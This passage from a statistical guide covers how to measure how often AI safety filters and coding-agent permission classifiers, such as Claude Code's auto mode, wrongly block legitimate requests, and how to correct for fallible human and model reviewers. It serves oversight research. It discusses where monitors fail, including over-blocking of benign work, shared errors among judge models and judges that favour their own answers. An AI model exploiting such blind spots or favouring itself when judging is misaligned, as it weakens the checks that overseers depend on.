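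A stratified sample fixes this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. The operator could read all 60 Vietnamese blocks and 240 of the other 1,440. Say that 45 of the 60 and 110 of the 240 are legitimate. Simply pooling the verdicts would give 155 out of 300, or 775 false blocks, which is too high because the sample contains five times too many Vietnamese blocks. Each stratum has to count in proportion to its real size:

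false blocks = Σ *N*ₕ × *x*ₕ / *n*ₕ = 60 × 45/60 + 1,440 × 110/240 = 705,

where *N*ₕ, *n*ₕ and *x*ₕ are the blocks, reviews and legitimate verdicts in stratum *h*. The operator now knows that three quarters of the Vietnamese blocks were wrong, apart from any reviewer mistakes. The price is small, since the margin on the overall total grows only from 76 to 83 blocks.

Languages are worth sampling as separate strata, partly because people use them for different things. For instance, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that conversations with Claude in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. A filter trained mostly on English examples may also be less accurate in other languages. The same reasoning applies to customers in security or biology, and to rules that rarely fire. If a rule on biological weapons accounts for 30 of the 1,500 blocks, it could be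 wrong every time and barely change the total.

Some strata, such as a language with six blocks a month, are too small to establish a rate for future months even when reviewers read everything in them. The operator can pool several months as long as neither the filter nor the policy changed in between.

### When reviewers find no mistakes

When a sample contains no false positives at all, the operator can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random harmless requests include no false positive is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

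upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Parallax* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, reports a 0% false positive rate because the guard blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The upper limit on the true rate is 5.8%, so a guard that wrongly blocks one legitimate action in 20 could still produce this result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar result more carefully. It found no false alarms among 20 components, but it gives an upper limit of 13.9% and restricts its claim to the kinds of component sampled.

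The access-control guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.17% for its false-block rate, while *BACGUARD* reports 0.22%, and either figure is defensible. The higher figure matches another standard formula, the Wilson interval, whose upper limit after zero errors is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *n* is the number of requests and *z* = 1.96. The Wilson limit is higher mainly because the interval is two-sided, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the top instead of 5%.

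The source of the requests matters more than the choice of formula. A script generated all 1,732 requests, so the limit applies only to requests the script could produce. *BACGUARD* acknowledges that only real traffic would test rare legitimate cases, which are the ones a guard is most likely to block wrongly.

Both formulas also assume that the cases are independent. In another test of the same guard, the 810 decisions on harmless requests came from 27 requests, each repeated 30 times. The guard's main version blocked none, and the reported upper limit on its block rate was 0.5%. But if a request that passes once will nearly always pass again, the test provides little more information than 27 independent cases would, and the upper limit is above 10%. The paper notes that these intervals measure consistency across repeats, not performance on new requests. Reviewers of live traffic can make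 the same mistake if they pick 30 users at random, read ten blocks from each, and treat the 300 verdicts as independent, because those verdicts may provide little more information than 30 would.

### Why allowed requests belong in the sample

Reviewers have to read allowed requests as well as blocked ones to estimate how many violations the filter misses. If they read only the blocked ones, a filter loosened until nearly every remaining block was correct would look excellent, even if it let most violations through.

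Violations among allowed requests are hard to estimate because they are very rare. In the example there are 200 among 998,500, so a random sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the operator can conclude only that there were fewer than about 3,000, by the rule of three. The filter caught an estimated 750 violations, based on the review of blocks, so its detection rate could be anything from 20% to 100%.

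A better method is to read more of the requests that look suspicious and correct for this afterwards. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to forbidden content. Each item gets a sampling weight

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε),

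where *C* is the number of views, *s* is a risk score from an existing safety model, and ν and γ set how strongly each one counts. The small constant ε ensures that even an item with a negligible score has some chance of selection. The chance of picking an item on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, *p* = *w* / Σ*w*. An AI model then labels the sampled items against the policy. The risk score affects only which items the model sees, never the label.

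To undo the uneven sampling, each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For chat requests, which have no view counts, *C* is 1 and the estimated share of violations is

Σ(*y* / *p*) / Σ(1 / *p*),

where *y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the sample.

Suppose 10,000 suspicious allowed requests have a weight of 0.5 and the other 988,500 have a weight of 0.005. With 2,000 reviews, about half will go to the suspicious requests. If those contain 150 of the 200 missed violations, reviewers will find about 15 of them. A plain random sample of the same size would find fewer than one on average. Each of the 15 represents about ten requests, so the estimate is about 150 missed violations.

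The other 50 violations are among the low-scoring requests, where each reviewed request represents about 990 requests. Reviewers will usually find none of these violations, and the estimate will stay near 150. In about one month in 20, they will find one, and the estimate will jump above 1,100. The method is right on average, but its estimate for any single month can be far off.

Pinterest's system therefore flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted items, and experts check those items by hand. The company also limits γ, which sets how strongly scores influence which items are sampled. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1. Pinterest uses a γ of 1 in production, where the samples for three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many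 violations as samples weighted by views alone.

A risk score that gets worse over time makes these estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline, the interval widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3%. This is useful for a filter operator, whose most convenient risk score comes from the filter under review.

### Auto mode's 0.4%

Anthropic has published a false positive rate based on real use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the two together 0.4%.

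The test used 10,000 real tool calls (commands and other actions the agent had tried to take), all from Anthropic employees. If nearly all were benign, the 0.4% rate means about 40 false blocks, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5% from sampling error alone. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it labelled the calls or how many it judged benign. If it assumed that its employees' calls were benign, 0.4% is the share of all calls that were flagged, and the actual false positive rate is lower.

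The denominator is uncertain too. Claude Code's rules approve file reads and edits inside the project before the classifier sees them, and it is unclear from the post whether the 10,000 calls include these. If they do, the rate among the calls that the classifier judged is higher than 0.4%.

A low rate per action can also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 100 benign calls and each has a 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one false block is 33%. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for the denial and usually finds another way. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives no new false positive rate, but reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, a figure that also counts correct denials.

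The 17% miss rate reported with the 0.4% comes from a very different sample of 52 overeager actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. With so few cases, the interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The sample excludes actions that nobody noticed, so the miss rate for those is unknown.

### The same filter on different work

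Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and found a false positive rate of 31.9% on the 160 actions that the classifier judged. This is about 80 times Anthropic's figure, but both could be right, because a false positive rate is an average over whatever kinds of legitimate work the sample contains:

overall rate = Σ (share of legitimate actions of each kind) × (false positive rate for that kind).

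Suppose 99% of legitimate actions are routine and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, while the other 1% are ambiguous and it wrongly blocks 31.9% of those. The overall rate is 0.4%. If ambiguous actions made up 5% instead, the same filter would have a rate of 1.7%. (The shares and the 0.1% are invented.)

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this variation directly in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran a later version of Claude Code on the same ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and its checker blocked 19 of 52 authorized actions, or 37%. On a set of banking and Slack tasks, it blocked about 12%. OpenAI's Codex wrongly blocked 10% on the first set and 0.7% on the second.

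They then made each user request more precise by adding a sentence that stated exactly what the agent could touch, for example only files in a certain environment that belonged to a certain user and project. When Claude Code's checker judged the same recorded actions again, its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The 42% differs from the earlier 37% because the checker doesn't always decide the same way twice.) The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more precise than what ordinary users would usually write. Still, a company whose staff write careful instructions could see far fewer false blocks than another company using the same filter.

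An operator should therefore be careful about applying a rate to a product or a group of customers that the sample didn't cover. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) measures unnecessary interruptions on 252 clean actions and warns that the result isn't the product's total interruption rate. If a company publishes separate rates for each kind of work, others can use them in the formula above with the shares of each kind of work in their own traffic.

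### Requests that reviewers can't read

Some customers have agreements under which the operator keeps none of their data, and others haven't consented to this use of it. Tamkin and colleagues left out business customers when they analysed how people use Claude. Their safety investigations covered some API traffic but skipped certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. When Anthropic compared harmful actions in auto mode with those under manual approval, it used only data from accounts that had opted in to its use for training and analysis.

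Reading more of the available requests doesn't fill this gap. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 blocks came from customers whose text the operator can't keep, and reviewers find that half of the other 1,200 were mistakes. That makes 600 false blocks, plus 0 to 300 among the unreadable ones, so the false share is between 40% and 60% even before sampling error. Assuming that the missing blocks resemble the rest would give 50%, but, as with replayed traffic, the excluded customers may do different work.

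If the operator is allowed to keep the filter's score and the rule that triggered the block, but not the text, it can narrow the range somewhat by comparing blocked requests it cannot read with readable ones of the same type. It could also ask the customers who sent the unreadable requests to review a random sample of their own blocked requests and report only the totals.

Reviewers should see more than the filter did where the log allows it. An agent's command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier command. Claude Code's checker doesn't read such outputs, partly to keep planted instructions from influencing it. Yang and colleagues had nine AI models judge job cancellations under explicit rules. The models approved 60% of the cancellations they should have blocked when they couldn't see the earlier outputs, and 4% when they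 could. Even a complete log may leave out facts a reviewer needs, such as a penetration tester's contract.

### Finding groups of false blocks

A random sample is good for estimating a total but poor at revealing patterns. If 15 of the 1,500 blocks came from students on the same networking course, a sample of 300 would include about three of them, and reviewers might not notice the connection. An alternative is to have an AI model sort many conversations by subject and then look for subjects that the filter flags too often.

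In Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, Claude first summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses those numbers to group similar summaries. Claude then writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

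To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags and low ratings suggested false positives. These included requests for help with résumés, perhaps because they are full of personal information, and programming questions related to security or networking. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

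Claude's rating is the reference label here, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share. Clusters are also unsuitable for measuring how common something is. The 2026 appendix for the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the tool puts each one in a single cluster. The cluster descriptions also tend to "assume the worst", partly because the prompt encourages Claude to name harmful behaviour. A cluster of harmless conversations may therefore carry an alarming title, which can make false blocks harder to find.

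Clusters seem best used to decide where to look. If one contains many blocked résumés, the operator can make blocked résumés a stratum and have reviewers judge a new random sample from it. The sample has to be new because the operator picked the cluster for looking bad, which can happen by chance.

Researchers still disagree about how well such tools protect privacy. *Urania* (2025) criticizes Clio's protections as heuristic and proposes a system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one person's data can have only a small effect on the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's.

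In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each (*Enabling independent research*, 2026). Before Anthropic published the resulting clusters, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would protect people better but could hide a small group such as the 70 security engineers with ten false blocks each. In 2024, at least, Anthropic's own safety team ran Clio without those minimums and could trace results to individual accounts, so it could have found such a group even when outside researchers could not.

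## Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

The estimate of 750 false blocks assumes that the reviewers judged all 300 sampled requests correctly, but reviewers make mistakes. An operator that knows how often its reviewers err in each direction can correct the estimate with a short formula, though measuring those error rates is harder than applying the formula.

### Why reviewers get requests wrong

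Some reviewers misunderstand the task, and others understand it but have to apply a vague policy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others disagreed about cases the policy left open, such as a chatbot that changed the subject instead of refusing. Better instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but somebody has to decide what the policy means in the cases it leaves open.

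Reviewers also lean towards a verdict they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community discussions by theme. The overlap between the workers' majority labels and GPT-4's was 40% when they worked unaided, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first. GPT-4's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.47 when graded against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Sorting quotations by theme is probably more subjective than applying a malware rule, so the effect on filter reviewers may be smaller. But any such effect would make the filter look more accurate than it is, which is one more reason to hide its decisions from reviewers.

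Specialist requests can look dangerous to people outside the field. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) includes pairs of similar biology tasks, such as producing a toxin and producing an antitoxin, that use the same laboratory methods. The safety filter in front of GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused only 4% after reasoning about them. A reviewer who knows little biology and judges requests by their vocabulary could easily make the same mistakes as the filter, and would then mark its false blocks as correct.

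The evidence that fatigue reduces reviewers' accuracy is weaker. In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced content moderators judged 200 posts each, and those who had done the job longer reported a stronger negative experience. This shows distress but doesn't show that their accuracy fell. An operator can test whether accuracy falls during a shift by slipping in requests that experts have already judged, some early in the shift and some late.

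### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often report agreement between two reviewers as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. The adjustment for chance can be large. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and an expert agreed on 86.8% of their verdicts about harmful mental-health counselling, but kappa was only 0.33. Both had rated most of the items harmful, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance.

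Agreement tends to be high when reviewers share a written policy and the cases are fairly clear. The three annotators in *CourtGuard* (2026) applied one policy to nine sets of model responses and reached an average kappa of 0.79, though individual sets ranged from 0.48 to 1. Reviewers tend to agree less on borderline cases. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues picked prompts that a classifier rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Kappa between their annotators was 0.55, and the new labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of prompts.

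Reviewers are likely to disagree more about a filter's blocks than about ordinary traffic, because the blocks include many borderline cases. Two annotators labelled Bluesky posts for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They had no disagreements in the set of safe posts, 120 in the set of posts that resembled moderated ones, and 163 in the set that Bluesky had moderated.

Kappa can be converted into accuracy under some simplifying assumptions. If half the requests are legitimate, and two reviewers err independently and equally often in both directions, a kappa of 0.55 means that each is right about 87% of the time. But reviewers also agree when they make the same mistake, so their real accuracy could be lower if they tend to share mistakes.

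### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To apply it to blocked requests, let θ be the true false share of blocks, *a* the share of legitimate requests that reviewers recognise as legitimate, and *b* the share of violating requests that they wrongly pass as legitimate. The share *p* that reviewers judge legitimate then has two parts, one from each kind of request:

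*p* = *a*θ + *b*(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* − *b* = (*a* − *b*)θ, and so

θ = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose the reviewers in the running example recognise 95% of legitimate requests and wrongly pass 10% of violating ones. They judged half of the sampled blocks legitimate, so the corrected false share is

(0.50 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 47%,

or about 706 of the 1,500 blocks. The uncorrected estimate was 750, and the true number is 700. The correction is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel. Across all 1,500 blocks, these reviewers would pass about 79 violating requests and reject about 35 legitimate ones, a net excess of 44.

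Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*) and too low when the true share is above it. With these reviewers, the threshold is 67%, so a filter whose blocks were nearly all mistakes would look somewhat better than it was.

The correction also widens the margin of error, because the operator has to estimate *a* and *b* from a calibration set, which is a collection of requests whose correct verdicts it knows. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

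[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*ᵥ + θ² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*ₗ ] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *n* is the number of reviewed blocks, and *m*ᵥ and *m*ₗ are the numbers of violating and legitimate requests in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the 95% margin in the example grows from 76 blocks to about 111. (Both figures allow for the fact that reviewers read a fifth of all the blocks.)

With a sample this small, the correction barely improves the estimate. The uncorrected estimate would typically miss the true number by about 59 blocks, and the corrected one by about 56. Correcting helps much more as the sample grows. If reviewers read all 1,500 blocks, the uncorrected estimate would have no sampling error but would still be about 45 too high.

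### When reviewers are barely better than chance

The denominator *a* − *b* is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1/*J*.

Suppose the reviewers recognised only 55% of legitimate requests and judged 45% of violating ones legitimate, so that *J* is 0.1. If they judged half of the sample legitimate, the formula would give a false share of 50%. If they judged 53% legitimate, which could easily happen by chance, it would give 80%, and if they judged 44% legitimate, it would give minus 10%. The margin of 5 percentage points for a sample of 300 becomes 50 points, even if the operator knows *a* and *b* exactly.

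At least some language models are reviewers this weak. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade another model's answers to biology questions and estimated the grader's *J* at 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Since that interval includes zero, no correction based on those grades can be trusted.

Too few calibration labels can also produce an impossible result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four estimates when one of the judge's two error rates was based on only three labels, and three of the results were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so the formula had no flags to scale up. Software often rounds a negative estimate to zero, but that zero doesn't show that the filter makes no false blocks.

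The formula is also only correct if reviewers make mistakes as often on the blocked requests as on the calibration set. If the calibration set contained mostly easy cases, reviewers may pass 20% of the violating requests instead of 10%. The correct estimate in the example would then be 40%, or 600 false blocks, but the operator would report 706 with no sign that the number was wrong.

Correcting for reviewers' mistakes is even less reliable when comparing two filters. A new filter may block subtler requests, on which reviewers err more often. Fiedler found that the same judge's *J* was 0.38 for a second model's biology answers, compared with 0.09 for the first model's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An operator comparing filter versions should measure its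 reviewers' error rates separately on each version's blocks.

### When no reviewer is known to be right

The most direct way to estimate *a* and *b* is to have experts judge a random subsample of the blocks again, without knowing the first verdicts. A virologist or a security engineer can often settle a case that a general reviewer can't, particularly if they can see more of the conversation or the customer's account details.

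The subsample has to include requests on which all reviewers agreed, because reviewers sometimes make the same mistake, and those shared mistakes also affect *a* and *b*. Many labelling projects recheck only the requests on which reviewers disagreed, which resolves the disputes but leaves the shared mistakes uncorrected.

Sometimes the operator has no such experts, or trusts them no more than anyone else. If several reviewers judge each request, a latent-class model, which treats the correct answer as a hidden variable, can estimate their error rates from the pattern of their verdicts. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the best-known example, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. A common way to fit it starts by treating the majority verdict on each request as correct. The software estimates each reviewer's error rates by comparing their verdicts with these provisional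 answers. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each request is legitimate, giving more weight to accurate reviewers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

This can work because the votes provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three reviewers with two possible verdicts can vote in eight ways, and the shares of those eight patterns give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the false share and two error rates for each reviewer.

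Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two reviewers are enough if there are two groups of requests with different false shares, such as blocks under a malware rule and blocks under a biology rule. If the reviewers err independently, the share of a group that both judge legitimate is

*a*₁*a*₂θ + *b*₁*b*₂(1 − θ),

where the subscripts identify the reviewers. Similar expressions cover the other combinations of verdicts. Each group supplies three independent numbers, which makes six, and the unknowns are four error rates and two false shares. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses the method on blood tests, lists a further assumption, that the tests are equally accurate in both groups. That seems doubtful for reviewers who know far more about malware than about viruses.

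Both models assume that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth, so if one reviewer wrongly passes a violating request, a second is no more likely to pass it than any other violating request. Shared training breaks this assumption. Suppose three reviewers learned in the same training session, wrongly, that exploit code is allowed whenever the user mentions a course, and that 80 of the 800 violating blocks involve such requests. If the reviewers are otherwise perfect, they will agree on every request, and the model will estimate an error rate of zero and 780 false blocks, which is 80 too many. Adding ten more reviewers from the same session would make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

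Reviewers can make the same errors without any shared training, because some requests are harder than others. Medical researchers have the same problem when two tests measure the same biomarker or both miss mild cases. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming that tests err independently biased the estimates and made their intervals too narrow. Even so, the latent-class model did much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. It is therefore a reasonable fallback, but even a small set of expert verdicts is valuable because it can reveal mistakes that all the reviewers share.

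### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge all 1,500 blocks for very little money and without fatigue, and it can give the same verdict each time it judges the same text. The more serious worry is that it may apply its own standard of safety instead of the operator's policy.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models safety policies that differed from the usual ones, for example by declaring sexual content acceptable. The models mostly kept to their original boundary between safe and unsafe content. They were better at using new facts, and explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 score by 0.06. A model judge may therefore be least reliable where an operator's policy is unusual, for example where it includes a deliberate safety margin or permits malware reverse engineering.

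Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features of a text could sway safety judgements, although length mostly did not. It recommends asking narrow questions about whether a text contains a particular kind of content. An operator could ask a model whether a request seeks working malware, then use ordinary software to apply the policy to the answer.

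Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / [ 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ ],

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers made ten judges out of five small open models by prompting each model in two ways. On a general set of paired answers, the ten had a ρ of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a ρ of 0.60 and were worth about 1.4. Each was right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from applying a policy to a request, but there is little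 reason to expect errors to be independent there.

A judge from the same model family as the filter is especially risky. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer. Similarly, if a filter blocks a harmless question about snake venom, a closely related judge may also label the question dangerous. If the filter wrongly blocked 700 requests, and the judge repeated 200 of those mistakes but made no others, the operator would report 500 false blocks.

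Researchers have also tested whether AI judges favour their own answers or those of related models, with mixed results. Every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written each answer made little difference. But *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to child-safety risks, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family. For a filter, mistakes that models share seem a bigger danger than favouritism, and switching to another company's model may not remove them. On the general set of paired answers, Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

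### Joining many model labels to a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a model's verdicts without assuming that they are right. People judge a random sample of blocks, the model judges all of them, and the difference between the two on the shared sample corrects the model's overall figure. Fiedler gives a formula that amounts to

θ = *H* + λ(*M* − *M*ₕ).

Here *H* is the share of the sample that people label legitimate, *M*ₕ is the share of the same sample that the model labels legitimate, and *M* is the share of the larger set that the model labels legitimate. The constant λ sets how much weight the estimate gives to the model's labels.

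Suppose experts read 300 of the 1,500 blocks and judge 147 legitimate, or 49%. The model judges 132 of the same 300 legitimate, or 44%, and 630 of all 1,500, or 42%. With λ = 1, the estimate is

49% + (42% − 44%) = 47%,

or 705 false blocks. The model alone would have given 630, and the experts alone 735. The model's verdicts are useful even though they are too strict, because they show that the experts' sample happened to contain slightly more legitimate-looking requests than the month as a whole.

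The gain in precision depends on how closely the model's verdicts match the experts' on individual requests. If they differ on 43 of the 300 requests, the margin of error falls from 76 blocks to 57. Without the model, the experts would have had to read about 460 blocked requests to get the same margin. If they differ on 120 of the 300, the margin with λ = 1 grows to about 96 blocks, and the operator would do better to ignore the model.

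A smaller λ limits the damage from a poor model, and λ = 0 leaves only the human estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. But the improvement can be marginal, as it was for the standard method when *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used models whose preferences correlated only weakly with people's.

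The method corrects the model's errors but not the human reviewers' errors. If ordinary reviewers with the 95% and 10% rates replaced the experts, the estimate would move back towards 745. The blocks that people review must also be a random sample of the blocks in question, and the reviewers must not see the model's verdicts. If they do, they may lean towards those verdicts, as Schroeder's crowdworkers did, and make the model's errors look smaller than they are.

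### When a request has no single right answer

All these corrections assume that every blocked request is either legitimate or not. Lee and colleagues say openly that they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved. Alloula and colleagues argue that safety judgements have no single correct answer, since a question about alcohol may be acceptable in one country and not in another. If they are right, it may be wrong to call a dissenting reviewer mistaken. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this criticism of the Dawid–Skene model, which can count a legitimate minority view as incompetence.

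The objection is weaker when reviewers judge requests against the operator's policy than when they judge safety in general, because the operator wrote the policy and can say what it meant. If reviewers disagree about whether a course exercise counts as malware development, the operator can amend the rule and have them judge those requests again. But some policies leave cases open on purpose, as Anthropic's does for low-risk dual-use requests, and even an expert can't give a correct verdict on those cases.

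For such cases, the operator can report how the verdicts were distributed instead of forcing each request into one category. Suppose five reviewers independently judge each of the 300 sampled blocks:

| Reviewers who judge the request legitimate | Requests in sample | Estimate for all 1,500 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 122 | 610 |
| 2 or 3 | 44 | 220 |
| 0 or 1 | 134 | 670 |

The operator could then report 610 fairly clear mistakes and 220 disputed blocks, which would put the number of false blocks between 610 and 830, before accounting for sampling error. A simple majority vote would have given 705 without showing that any blocks were disputed.

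A split vote doesn't prove that a request is disputable, because careless errors also split votes. Five reviewers with the 95% and 10% rates, erring independently, would split three to two on about 16 of the 300 requests even if every request had a clear answer. The table has 44 such splits, so many of them probably reflect real disagreement about the policy. The operator can check by asking the reviewers to discuss a few of these requests. In the Bluesky project, discussion resolved 21 of the 31 disagreements about randomly chosen posts.

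The distribution also depends on who the reviewers are. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some responses unsafe that the overall majority had marked safe. An operator whose reviewers all come from one country or profession may therefore find few disputes among them, even though its users could disagree with many of the verdicts.

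## Human overrides as evidence

Many filters let the person whose work they interrupt go ahead anyway, a decision called an override. This person usually knows facts that even careful reviewers can't see, so overrides provide some evidence about false positives, but usually far less than their number suggests.

### How overrides arise and what they record

Coding agents generate many overrides because they often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. The user can approve the action once or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. The log then shows the proposed command and the user's click, but not whether the user understood the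 command.

Systems that look for data leaks often prompt users to give a reason for an override as well. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a feature called push protection blocks uploads that seem to contain a password or another secret. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, a programmer who bypasses the block chooses between "It's used in tests", "It's a false positive" and "I'll fix it later". GitHub stores the reason in an alert, adds the bypass to an audit log and emails the administrators who follow the project.

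An allow rule exempts a whole kind of action from future checks. Administrators write such rules for a company, and users write them for themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Some 43% had rules that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. One such rule can replace thousands of individual approvals, so nobody reviews the actions it allows.

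Overrides are a free and immediate source of data, but counting each one as a false positive assumes that the person examined the warning, that they were judging the same question as the operator's policy, and that the warning signalled a problem. The last assumption doesn't always hold. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, whether or not they looked suspicious, so a high approval rate doesn't show that its prompts were mistaken.

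### The 1,053 testers

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The same people evidently do say no when they have something substantial to read, although someone who rejects a plan may just want the software built differently. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It would be more useful to know what people do when a command is dangerous.

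Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

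Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and had stopped six that it allowed. This comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure auto mode's false positive rate.

Real users might well do better than these testers, who were not working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose. Research on browser warnings suggests that the setting can matter a great deal. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites two laboratory studies in which 55% to 80% of participants clicked through Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. In the paper's own data from ordinary browsing, with a slightly different version of the warning, the figure was 33%. More than 40% of participants in one of the laboratory studies said the setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic was also arguing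 for a new default, and low human scores helped its case.

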